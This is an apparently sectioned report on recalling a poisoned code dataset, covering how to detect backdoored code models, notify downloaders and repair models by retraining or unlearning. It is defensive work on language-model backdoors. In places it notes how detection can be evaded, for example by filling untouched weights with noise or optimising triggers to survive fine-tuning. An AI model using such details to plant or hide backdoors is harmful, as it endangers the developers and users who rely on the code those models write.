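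Later work extended such tests to models that had changed more. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) remove the structure that training produces in all models of this type, then compare what remains. On their benchmarks, which used fairly small models, the method perfectly separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned (partly deleted) and quantized (compressed) descendants from unrelated models. It also correctly identified three of ten public models as relatives of Llama 2 and the other seven as unrelated.

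A recall needs more evidence than shared ancestry, because thousands of clean code models started from the same few base models as the compromised one. The investigator has to show that a suspect model is closer to the compromised model than to their common base, for example by subtracting the base's weights from both and comparing the differences. The perfect benchmark score doesn't show how well this would work.

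Weight tests also miss student models that picked up a backdoor from a compromised teacher, since Thakur and Khoury deliberately count students as unrelated to their teachers. A true descendant may have lost the backdoor, so a match in the weights is a good reason to run the trigger test but does not replace it.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares outputs, so it doesn't need the suspect model's weights. The test sends random prompts to the suspect, its supposed parent and several control models, and checks whether the suspect agrees with the parent unusually often. Here too, the controls need to include other models built on the same base as the compromised model, or the test may detect only that shared base.

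### Scanning for an unknown trigger

Sometimes nobody knows the trigger, for example because the bad rows were lost when the hub deleted the dataset. The investigator then has to look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself.

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for this that starts with the text the model leaks. It looks for fragments that recur in the leaked text, then scores each one by adding it to ordinary prompts and measuring three signs of a backdoor:

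$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\right)$$

Here *P* is a set of ordinary prompts and *x* is the candidate trigger. The first term is low when the model processes the rest of the prompt almost independently of the candidate. The second is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable. The third is low when the candidate moves the output away from the model's usual answer. The Greek letters weight the terms. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and compares the model's answers with and without each one.

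It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence. For backdoors that made a model write insecure code, it counted a candidate as a trigger if it at least doubled the share of programs that the static analyser CodeQL flagged as vulnerable. It caught five of six such models, one of them with a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still worked. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 20%.

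The scanner works best on fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's output was related to the backdoor.

Another approach is to look for the trigger in the model's weights, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, did this with two small models and identified a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. But an attacker who knew about the method could defeat it every time, without weakening the backdoor, by leaving some of the weights unchanged during training and filling them with noise.

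CodeScan, by Yan and colleagues, is the most relevant scanner for code, and it needs neither the model's weights nor the trigger. It works because a backdoored model will often complete the planted code once given the first token, even without the trigger. The investigator chooses a type of security flaw and 20 unfinished programs in which it could occur. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of all 20 and collects the completions, then repeats this for each token in a large vocabulary. It replaces details such as variable names with placeholders so that it can match completions by structure. If one structure dominates the completions for a token, a language model checks it for the chosen flaw.

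CodeScan detected all the poisoned 7-billion-parameter models in the main experiment and wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean ones. The investigator has to supply only the type of flaw, which an advisory would normally name. But the attackers in these experiments poisoned 1% to 5% of the training data, at least four times the share in the invented dataset. CodeScan also can't distinguish planted flaws from those a model learned from ordinary code. The danger to users may be the same, but a model that learned the flaw from ordinary code isn't evidence that its maker used the recalled dataset.

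### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when few models are affected. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 code models have learned the planted behaviour. A test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 45 affected models and about 100 clean ones, so the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 50}{0.9 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 9{,}950} = \frac{45}{144.5} \approx 31\%$$

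Fewer than a third of the owners would receive a justified warning.

A second test can fix this if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. With the same accuracy, it would also flag 40 or 41 of the 45 affected models and only about one of the clean ones, so nearly 98% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the two tests together would miss about 10 of the 50 affected models, up from 5 with the first test alone.

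| | Affected models flagged | Clean models flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| Both tests, independent errors | 40 or 41 | about 1 | 98% |
| Both tests, half the false alarms repeated | 40 or 41 | about 50 | 45% |

The last row shows what happens when the errors overlap. A trigger test and CodeScan might both flag a clean model that often writes insecure code for that kind of task. Comparing the answers with and without the trigger reduces this risk, because such a model should write insecure code in both cases. Running the same test twice would be worse than running two different tests, since the second run would probably repeat many of the first run's errors.

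Both tests have to address the same question. Requiring a positive result from both dataset inference and the trigger test would clear models that inherited the backdoor from a parent model, although their users are in just as much danger. It would be better to use two tests of behaviour to decide whether a model is dangerous, and report the evidence about its training separately.

Real tests may raise more false alarms than the one in the example. If CodeScan wrongly flagged 2 in 27 clean models across the hub, it would raise about 740 false alarms, and even if it found all 50 affected models, only 6% of its alarms would be correct. To be 95% confident that a test's false-alarm rate is as low as 1%, researchers would have to run it on about 300 clean models without a single false alarm.

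Narrowing the search helps as much as improving the test. If lineage records and weight comparisons cut the list to 1,000 models, of which 40 are affected, the first test would flag 36 affected models and about 10 clean ones. Almost four in five flagged models would then be affected, even without a second test.

Yan and colleagues allowed up to six hours for each scan, so 10,000 scans could take up to 60,000 machine hours. A trigger test needs only a few hundred short answers from each model. When the trigger is known, it makes sense to run that test first and keep the slower scans for suspicious cases.

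### Models behind a paid interface

When investigators can reach a model only through a paid service, they can't examine its weights. They therefore can't compare weights or use Microsoft's scanner, which The Hacker News (2026) reported does not work on proprietary models. Membership inference requires the service to return the probabilities of the tokens in a text the investigator supplies. Companies have little reason to offer this, and Zhou and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude returned only text.

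The trigger test and the text-only form of dataset inference still work. CodeScan also needs only text, but the service has to let users supply the beginning of the code for the model to continue. A chat service that always starts a fresh answer may not allow this.

*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another test, for models that customers can fine-tune. The tester fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the dataset and compares its answers to the remaining prompts before and after. The tester then measures the same change on data the model definitely hasn't seen. If the two sets of changes differ significantly, the model had probably already trained on the dataset. As with other forms of dataset inference, the reliability of the result depends on the quality of the unseen data.

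Tests run through a company's service may also not show how the model behaves on its own. The company can add instructions to each request, filter the answers, or replace the model without changing its name, so investigators should record the date of each test and repeat it later. Once a trigger is public, a company could block requests that contain it. The model would then pass the trigger test with its backdoor intact, and part of the trigger, or a similar word, might still activate it.

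## Reaching the people who hold an affected dataset or model

Suppose the investigators in the invented incident have found 12 models that list the dataset and a few others that fail the trigger test. Somebody still has to notify the owners of those models, as well as people who downloaded the second revision but haven't trained on it yet. Package alerts work because a program already has a list of what each project has installed, but with a dataset, somebody first has to find out who has a copy.

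### Lists of people who took the data

Owners have the best list of users when a dataset is gated, which means that users must log in and request access before they can download it. The owner can then download an access report. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the report for gated models gives each user's account name, full name and email address, the time of the request, and whether it is pending, accepted or rejected. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* states that owners can get access reports for datasets too. Gating can take little work, since the owner can let the hub accept everyone who agrees to share their contact details. CLEAR Global's *Sharing data on Hugging Face and platform access* explains that the organisation gates some of its speech datasets partly to keep track of who is using them.

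An access report shows when people asked for the data, but not what they downloaded. Someone who got access to the invented dataset in January could have the clean first revision, the altered second one, both or neither. Someone who got access in June probably has clean data, but could have loaded the second revision to repeat an earlier experiment. The maintainers would therefore have to write to everyone they had accepted. When an organisation gates a whole collection, the report doesn't even show which dataset or model a person wanted, because a single request gives access to everything in the collection, including anything added later.

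The report also goes to the dataset's owner. An attacker who took over the owner's account could download the names and email addresses of everyone who might have used the poisoned rows. In that case the hub would have to send the warning itself.

For datasets that aren't gated, only the hub's own records could help identify who downloaded them. A signed-in user's download includes a token that identifies the account, so the hub could in principle list the accounts that fetched a particular revision. Such a list would be more precise than an access report, but Hugging Face doesn't document one for dataset owners.

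The hub would also have to keep its download records long enough. The second revision of the invented dataset was current from 1 March to 1 May, and investigators confirmed the problem on 2 September. If the hub deleted records after 90 days, it would have none from before 4 June.

Even complete records would miss many people. Anyone can download an ordinary public dataset without an account, and the hub then gets little more than a network address, which may belong to a university or a cloud company. Hugging Face explains that users can also copy a whole dataset with Git, and they can then pass it on. If one engineer downloads a dataset for a hundred colleagues and then changes jobs, the warning goes to someone who no longer works there. People who got the data from a mirror, such as a file-sharing site, do not appear in the hub's records.

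### Warnings on a page and warnings in the code

Investigators can contact the owner of a public model without knowing their email address by opening a discussion on the model's page. The owner has to read the discussion, though, and users of the model will see it only if they visit the page. Experience with unsafe model files suggests that people's programs often keep using a model after a warning appears on its page.

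Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI's public database had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names, followed the `base_model` tags to find models built from them, and looked for them in Spaces, the applications people host on Hugging Face.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found | What mentioned or used them |
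|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories, with 21,313 mentions |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 111 repositories, with 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Hugging Face had made the most frequently mentioned model for automated tests, so some of the mentions are probably harmless. The next, a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, carried a flag warning that opening its file could run an attacker's code. The classifier appeared in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications, and people had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which had switched to a safer file format.

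Nguyen and colleagues also examined 1,156 Python files that mentioned flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they found included checking the model's identity or integrity before loading it. In 553 places, the code loaded a flagged model in a way that left the program open to the problem described in the warning.

These figures don't measure how well warnings work. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many projects would have used the models without a flag, or how many stopped after seeing one. A model's name in a file also doesn't prove that anyone runs the program. The flags mostly concern files that can run code when someone opens them, not poisoned training data.

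Developers get no signal when they load a flagged model, which is the more useful finding for a dataset recall. Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding a warning or an approval request to the functions that download files from the hub. Many AI frameworks rely on the same few functions, so changing them would cover a lot of programs.

The library that loads a dataset could check each requested revision against a public list of compromised ones and warn the developer just before training, which is the best time for a warning. Automatic warnings also suit Python developers, most of whom rarely check whether a package is still maintained.

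A library warning would miss anyone with an old version of the library and any program that reads the data from a company's own storage. It would also miss derived datasets that nobody had added to the list. If the library uses a saved copy without contacting the hub, it can warn the user only if it has already downloaded the list.

That leaves a public announcement, the only way to reach people whom nobody can identify. Hugging Face made one on 16 July 2026, after an intruder accessed some of its internal datasets and credentials. It advised users to replace their access tokens and promised to contact any affected parties directly "as required". It had found no tampering with public datasets, so the promise didn't concern people who had downloaded one. But the announcement shows that the hub can publish a disclosure within days. In the comments, a reader asked whether there was a feed for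 future security incidents.

| Channel | Who gets the warning | Who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Access report | People who requested a gated dataset | Anyone who got a copy from somebody else |
| Hub's download records | Signed-in downloaders, if the hub keeps and uses the records | Anonymous downloaders and users of mirrors |
| Discussion on a model's page | The owner and visitors to the page | Owners who ignore it, and makers of private models |
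| Warning in the loading library | Anyone who loads a listed revision with a current library | Users of unlisted copies or files stored elsewhere |
| Public announcement | Anyone who reads it, including companies that keep their data secret | Everyone else |

### Experiments with mass warnings

Nobody appears to have tested how owners of AI models respond to a warning about their training data. The closest evidence comes from studies in which researchers directly warned thousands of owners of insecure websites and servers and left others unwarned for comparison.

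For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues wrote to thousands of organisations about security problems such as industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. They varied whom they contacted, how much detail they gave, and whether they linked to a website or translated the message. Writing directly to the network's registered contact, with the details in the message itself, worked best. Even so, most recipients did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem, and repeating the message didn't help.

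In the same year, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, divided 44,790 vulnerable websites into five equal groups. They warned one group through general addresses such as info@, one through the domain's registered contact, one through the hosting provider, and one through coordinating bodies such as national emergency response teams. The fifth group got no warning. All but 925 of the sites ran outdated versions of WordPress, a program for building websites. After a month, 25.8% of the warned WordPress sites were safe, compared with 23.3% of the unwarned ones, many of which had received a routine update.

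The other 925 sites had their own flaws, which no ready-made update could fix. Warnings made more difference for these sites. Of those warned, 12.6% were fixed, compared with 2.2% of unwarned sites. A backdoored model is more like these sites, because no routine update will remove the backdoor. Without a warning, its owner would probably never do anything about it.

The main obstacle was getting the message to someone who would read it. Stock and colleagues sent reports on 35,832 sites, but recipients opened only 5.8% of the reports. About 40% of the reports that a site's owner read led to a fix.

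Two years later, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, looked at where the messages get lost. They tried six kinds of email on more than 20,000 websites, some with outdated WordPress versions and others that accidentally exposed their source code. One kind contained an image that showed when somebody had opened the message. Of 1,548 such emails about exposed source code, recipients opened at least 490, then read the full report in 129 cases and fixed the problem in 96 of those. The share that got through every stage was

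$$\frac{490}{1548} \times \frac{129}{490} \times \frac{96}{129} = \frac{96}{1548} \approx 6.2\%$$

Another 87 owners opened the email and fixed the problem without reading the report, so the email itself should contain enough information to act on. Spam filters probably stopped many of the other emails. Recipients whose mail went through Google opened about 10% of the messages, compared with 37% for most other providers. Telephone calls, letters and social media were no more promising and took much more work.

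A dataset hub has an advantage because it can write to its own users. *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared emails to public contact addresses with messages through Google Search Console, a service that website owners sign up for, and found evidence that Search Console worked better. Changing the wording had no measurable effect. The messages differed in both sender and channel, so the study can't show which mattered, but a notice from Hugging Face to an account holder would have both advantages.

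Later work also suggests that a warning's wording and sender matter less than people might expect. *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2025) reports on warnings emailed to the owners of 581 hacked German websites. The emails came from a university, a hosting provider or the federal emergency response team. Some mentioned damage to the site's reputation, some mentioned the risk that the provider would block it, and some mentioned neither. Eight weeks later, 42% of the sites were clean. Warned owners did significantly better than unwarned ones, but neither the sender nor the message made a significant difference. The researchers then interviewed 42 owners who hadn't fixed their sites, and many had overlooked the email or taken it for spam.

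The assignment wasn't entirely random, since the hosting providers wrote only to their own customers and the team always warned schools and hospitals. The result also has exceptions, in cases where owners faced real consequences. Hennig and colleagues describe an earlier German experiment on privacy violations, in which the share of fixed sites ranged from 33.9% to 76.3% depending on the message, sender and channel. Warnings from a university's law group that mentioned legal duties worked better than those from computer scientists. Hennig and colleagues also describe another part of the work by Zeng and colleagues, on security certificates that browsers were about to reject. About 90% of the owners replaced their certificates within 40 days, whether or not they received a warning. A library that blocks a bad revision from loading might therefore be more effective than any email.

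The case closest to poisoned code is a flaw that let attackers read private files on a web server, which developers had copied from one project to another for about 15 years. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025) found it in 1,756 projects on GitHub. They sent full reports to 464 of them, most with a finished fix that the maintainer only had to accept. Only 63 projects fixed the flaw. Of 31 very popular projects that the team contacted privately, 13 fixed it.

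| Problem | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated WordPress (Stock and colleagues, 2016) | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Flaws specific to a site (Stock and colleagues, 2016) | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Exposed source code (Stock and colleagues, 2018) | 24.1% | 13.0% |
| Outdated WordPress (Stock and colleagues, 2018) | 16.5% | 14.2% |
| Hacked German sites (Hennig and colleagues) | 42.0% | Significantly lower |
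| Copied code flaw (Akhoundali and colleagues) | 13.6% | No comparison group |

Five of the 12 declared models' makers would act if they responded at the same rate as the German website owners, and one or two would at the rate of the GitHub maintainers. The true number could be higher, because the hub has an address for every account, which may make model makers easier to reach. It could also be lower than either estimate, because retraining a model takes far more effort than accepting a finished repair.

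### How much to tell, and how soon

Security researchers often warn the people responsible for a flawed product privately and give them time to fix it before telling the public. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) used this approach for forks, which are separately maintained copies of a software project, that still had flaws the original project had already fixed. The researchers wrote to the maintainers of each fork they had confirmed as affected and offered to help.

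Such an embargo exists because attackers read public warnings too. Stock and colleagues recall that in 2014, attackers broke into thousands of websites within seven hours of the announcement of a flaw in Drupal, another program for building websites. But whoever planted a backdoor already knows its trigger, so keeping it secret protects users only from other attackers. Meanwhile, more people may train on the altered rows each day that passes without a public warning.

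The warning about the dataset therefore shouldn't wait until the trigger is published, which in the example record happens after three months. The hub can block the bad revision and announce it as soon as somebody confirms the problem. Maintainers of derived datasets should hear before other users or at the same time, because each may be passing the rows on to many more people.

Warnings work better when they include details. In the 2018 experiment, one group got a friendly first email that mentioned a security problem and offered the details on request. For exposed source code, this group read the full report slightly more often than any other but had the lowest share of fixes among the warned groups. The first message about the invented dataset should therefore include the revision, the row hashes and clear instructions. It should leave out only the trigger, which owners can request if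 they want to test their models.

Public discussions can reveal a flaw even if they contain no details. Akhoundali and colleagues opened public issues on less popular projects, asking only for a private way to talk. They didn't open these issues on projects with more than 200 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), because attackers could have noticed which projects were getting the requests and guessed the flaw. Widely used code models call for the same caution. A curious attacker who saw a burst of vague security messages on the pages of a dozen models would look for what the models had in common, and might find the affected dataset in their `datasets` tags.

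Naming a model is harder to justify when the evidence is a test result. With the error rates in the earlier example, fewer than a third of the models flagged by a single test had learned the planted behaviour, so publishing the whole list would damage the reputations of more than two clean models for every compromised one. Intermediaries can also overreact. During the 2016 experiment, some hosting providers threatened to take customers' websites offline if the customers didn't fix the problem quickly, and one provider threatened to sue the researchers' university.

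Investigators can avoid much of this by asking before they accuse. If a model card names the dataset, they can write to the maker, point this out, and ask which revision was used. The message is accurate even if the model turns out to be clean. If the only evidence is a test result, investigators should send it to the owner privately, with instructions for repeating the test. If the owner doesn't reply and a second, independent test confirms the result, the danger to users is a good reason to publish.

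Better records of downloads would make all these warnings easier to deliver, but a list of who downloaded which dataset can also reveal what a company is building and help a thief pick targets. Names, email addresses and often network addresses are personal data under EU law, so a hub would need a legal basis for keeping them and couldn't keep them indefinitely. Akhoundali and colleagues could have collected developers' email addresses from the history of their projects but decided against it, partly for privacy reasons.

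A hub could instead let downloaders leave an address that it uses only for security warnings and deletes after a fixed time. Users who want to stay anonymous could decline. A warning in the loading library is even less intrusive if the library downloads the complete list of bad revisions and checks the user's copy against it on the user's own computer, because then nobody has to know who holds the data.

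### Who has to warn

No EU or US law clearly requires the publisher of a free dataset to tell past downloaders that it was poisoned, though two EU laws cover parts of the problem.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market when the requirement began. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the requirement since August 2026. In a recall, investigators could search these summaries for the name of the compromised dataset.

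They would probably find few of the models they need. The Commission's template asks providers to name large public datasets, but lets them describe smaller ones, such as a set of 80,000 programming requests, in general terms. Most companies that fine-tune someone else's model also have no such duty. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally become providers only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and fine-tuning on the invented dataset would take far less.

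The AI Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the authorities. But a serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The discovery of 200 poisoned rows wouldn't count unless they had led to harm of this kind. Under the Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must correct or recall a faulty system and inform the organisations using it, but an ordinary code assistant isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

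The second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer to imposing a duty to warn. It covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, and inform affected users. These duties also apply to products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements don't take effect until 11 December 2027.

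A dataset on a hub probably falls outside the Act, which defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. A code instruction dataset contains code, but only as examples for a model to learn from, and nobody installs it as part of a system. Many datasets would be exempt anyway because their publishers offer them free and outside any commercial activity.

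A code assistant that a company sells for installation on customers' computers is a much clearer case. If attackers were using a backdoor in its model, the company would have to report it and tell its users. If the company had only discovered that it trained on the bad revision, its duty to report is less certain. Without evidence of an attack, there is no actively exploited vulnerability. But severe incidents include those that could lead to malicious code in a product or on a user's systems, and a company could reasonably conclude that poisoned training data qualifies. Either way, the duty falls on the company and doesn't require the dataset's publisher or the hub to warn anyone else who used the same rows.

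In the United States, federal guidance is voluntary. In May 2025, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and several partners advised organisations to track where their AI data came from and to use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. An organisation that followed this advice could quickly check whether it had the second revision, once someone had told it to look. A CISA playbook from January 2025 encourages companies to share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and with one another.

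## Repairing or replacing an affected model

A developer who learns that a package has a security flaw can usually install a fixed version that the maintainer has prepared for everyone. Owners of backdoored models have no equivalent. The maintainers of the invented dataset have published a clean third revision, but downloading it doesn't change a model already trained on the second. During training, each row shifts the weights slightly, and the effect of later rows depends on those earlier shifts. An owner therefore can't remove the 200 altered rows by deleting one part of the model. The maintainers also can't make one repaired model for everyone, because the owners started from different models and mixed in different data.

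The people running a dataset recall can only ask each model's owner to act. Even The Stack's terms cover only the data, not the models trained on it. The owner has to find out which revision of the dataset the model was trained on, stop offering the model if a trigger test confirms the backdoor, retrain or repair it, test it again, and warn anyone who built on it.

### Taking the model out of use

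Withdrawing the model is the quickest response. A company that runs its model as a service can switch its customers to an older version, provided it finished training that version before 1 March. The owner of a downloadable model can remove it from the hub, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using it, and someone may upload another copy, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Owners who can't withdraw a model immediately can check its output while they train a replacement. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, advise treating all output from language models as untrusted and assessing any code before running it. A static analyser can do part of this assessment, although Semgrep missed many of the poisoned rows in Improta's test. A service can also block requests that contain a known trigger, but a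 fragment of the trigger may still activate the backdoor. These checks reduce the harm for a few weeks but leave the backdoor in place.

### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

The most reliable repair is to go back to the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before training reached the bad rows, and repeat the training from there with clean data. For most fine-tuned models, that checkpoint is the public base model, which the owner can download again.

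This is often cheap. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If the 80,000 rows average 500 tokens, one pass through them with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{7}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{18}$$

operations, or a little over an hour on a chip that manages 400 trillion per second. Testing the new model could easily cost more than training it.

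Retraining takes much more compute if the bad rows entered during pretraining. By the same rule, each 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens would take about 14,000 hours to retrain on that chip. Owners who fine-tune in several stages also have to repeat every stage after the compromised one, which requires the old data and settings. Before retraining, owners should search their other datasets for the hashes of the bad rows, since a merged dataset could put the same rows back.

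### Further training on clean data

An owner who can't revert to an earlier version of the model may keep training the current one on clean data, hoping to overwrite the backdoor. Experiments on whether this works have produced sharply conflicting results.

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 1,000 rows from DolphinCoder, a real code instruction dataset, and replaced a fifth of them with copies of one planted pair: a request for an encryption function and an answer containing a fixed key that an attacker would know. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, learned to reproduce keys of up to 100 characters. After further training on clean data, its answers contained no part of the key.

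Tran and colleagues got nearly the opposite result using the developer's formatting style as the trigger. After they fine-tuned their poisoned code models on 8,000 secure scripts, a poisoned model still wrote vulnerable code in more than 75% of triggered cases.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested several repairs on 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models. One backdoor made the models insert a secret access key into code. Training the models on general requests with the trigger added, paired with normal answers, left this backdoor working at least 84% of the time.

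| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Later training | Success of the attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A fixed key in one encryption function | Clean data | No part of the key appeared |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Obeying harmful requests | Up to 100,000 clean rows | Near zero |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Answering in German | 100 corrective rows | Below 30% |
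| Tran and colleagues | Insecure code | 8,000 secure scripts | Over 75% |
| Kim and colleagues | An access key in code | General requests containing the trigger | 84% to 91.5% |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Lin and colleagues counted a success only if the model reproduced characters of the exact key. Their planted answer also used an insecure encryption mode, and a model could stop reproducing the key but still use that mode. Tran and colleagues counted any answer with the chosen weakness, which is closer to what matters in a recall.

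The clean data also has to be relevant to the planted behaviour. Lin and colleagues suggest that their key was easy to remove because it was so unlike the clean data. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor affected only programming requests, so general requests probably gave the model little to unlearn. Souly and colleagues' 100 corrective rows addressed the planted behaviour directly by pairing German questions with English answers. They weakened the backdoor considerably but did not remove it.

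Some attackers design backdoors to survive further training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean training reduced the success rate of simple triggers to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another, while specially optimised triggers survived. An owner who doesn't know which kind of backdoor a model has can't assume that training on a few thousand clean rows will remove it.

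### Unlearning the bad rows

Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain rows, at a fraction of the cost of retraining. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the bad rows, so that their answers become less probable. Owners usually combine it with normal training on clean rows:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{bad}}$$

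Lowering the probability of one bad answer doesn't ensure that a good one becomes the most likely. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain this for models that sort text into categories. Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's category and raises each other category's score in proportion to its current probability. The trigger may therefore start producing a different wrong answer. In a code model, that answer could be another insecure function. Their method instead trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger.

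*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each one every poisoned row and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. The models were ResNet-18, an image classifier, and GPT-2, an early language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews. The backdoor tests poisoned 1.5% of the training data.

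No method matched retraining across the attacks, though some did well against particular attacks. When poisoned images had cut ResNet-18's accuracy to 69.6%, continued training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. But the same method typically failed against attacks aimed at specific images.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned rows seem to move a model further than ordinary rows do, so undoing their effect takes more training than the budget allows. Poisoned rows also seem to move the model in a direction that clean rows barely affect, which may help explain why further training on clean rows sometimes fails.

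The team also found that most of the methods appeared successful on a standard membership inference test, which looks for signs that a model was trained on particular rows, even when traces of the poison remained. To prove a repair, an owner therefore needs a negative result from the trigger test as well.

Other comparisons found similar limits. Results in *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that includes poisoned image models, varied greatly with the type of poisoning. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, two removal methods did not reliably remove a backdoor in the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers.

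A newer method uses an old checkpoint. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, fine-tune the checkpoint on only the bad rows, measure how its weights change, and subtract that change from the current model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{current}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{checkpoint + bad rows}} - \theta_{\text{checkpoint}})$$

Here *α* sets the size of the correction. The amount of training depends on the number of bad rows, so the owner would train on 200 rows instead of 79,800. The method could suit a model that went through expensive later training. It often beat earlier methods on benchmarks for removing facts and passages from books, but those benchmarks don't include backdoors.

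### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, needs neither a clean checkpoint nor the poisoned rows, but it does need the trigger. It compares the model's average internal activity on requests with and without the trigger. The difference gives a direction *b* associated with the backdoor. NEEDLE then edits the weight matrices *W* in the middle and later layers so that they no longer write anything in that direction:

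$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u \rVert^{2}}$$

The vector *u* is the part of *b* that doesn't overlap with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Removing the backdoor without excluding this overlap also made one model more willing to help with such requests.

NEEDLE reduced the average success rate of six attacks from about 99% to 1.7% on Gemma and 5% on Qwen, with less than 1% average loss of ability. It stopped the code attack completely on both models. These results are much better than Pawelczyk and colleagues' results, but the tasks differ. Kim and colleagues knew the trigger and checked whether it still worked, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues used general methods and also looked for subtler traces.

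The comparison with fine-tuning also gives NEEDLE an advantage, because NEEDLE used programming requests to find the direction for the code attack, while the fine-tuning used general requests. The code attack inserted a secret key, which is more distinctive than an ordinary insecure function call. NEEDLE is a promising repair for the invented incident, but the owner would have to test it on the actual flaw.

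When nobody knows a backdoor's trigger, the model's owner could try to weaken the backdoor by planting a second one with a known trigger and then removing that one through further training. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes this because the two backdoors may share internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also found that removing one backdoor can suppress others, but warns that attackers could design backdoors that avoid this effect.

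### When some of the bad rows are unknown

Retraining works only if the new data is clean. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues studied what happens when a developer has found only some of the bad examples. They poisoned 500 images, 1% of the training data for image classifiers, by adding a small white pattern and a wrong label to each. Retraining without the known bad images brought no improvement until the developer had identified at least 80% of the 500 poisoned images.

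Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a backdoor when only 10% of the bad images were known. The method finds weights that matter far more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data, and shrinks them. The backdoor depended heavily on a few such weights, so a small sample was enough to locate them. But accuracy on other images fell by about 9 percentage points on one dataset and 3 on another. The method also failed when two labels, such as cats and dogs, were mixed up, because that error was spread over many weights. Schoepf and Foster (2024) modified the method in *Potion* and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

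Suppose investigators know only 50 of the 200 altered rows in the invented dataset. If an owner deletes those 50 and retrains on the rest of the second revision, 150 bad rows remain, and the new model would probably have the backdoor again. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch languages after a trigger, 50 to 90 planted rows were enough for a success rate above 80% at every dataset size they tried. Even removing 150 of the altered rows might not be enough, because the remaining 50 would be at the low end of that range.

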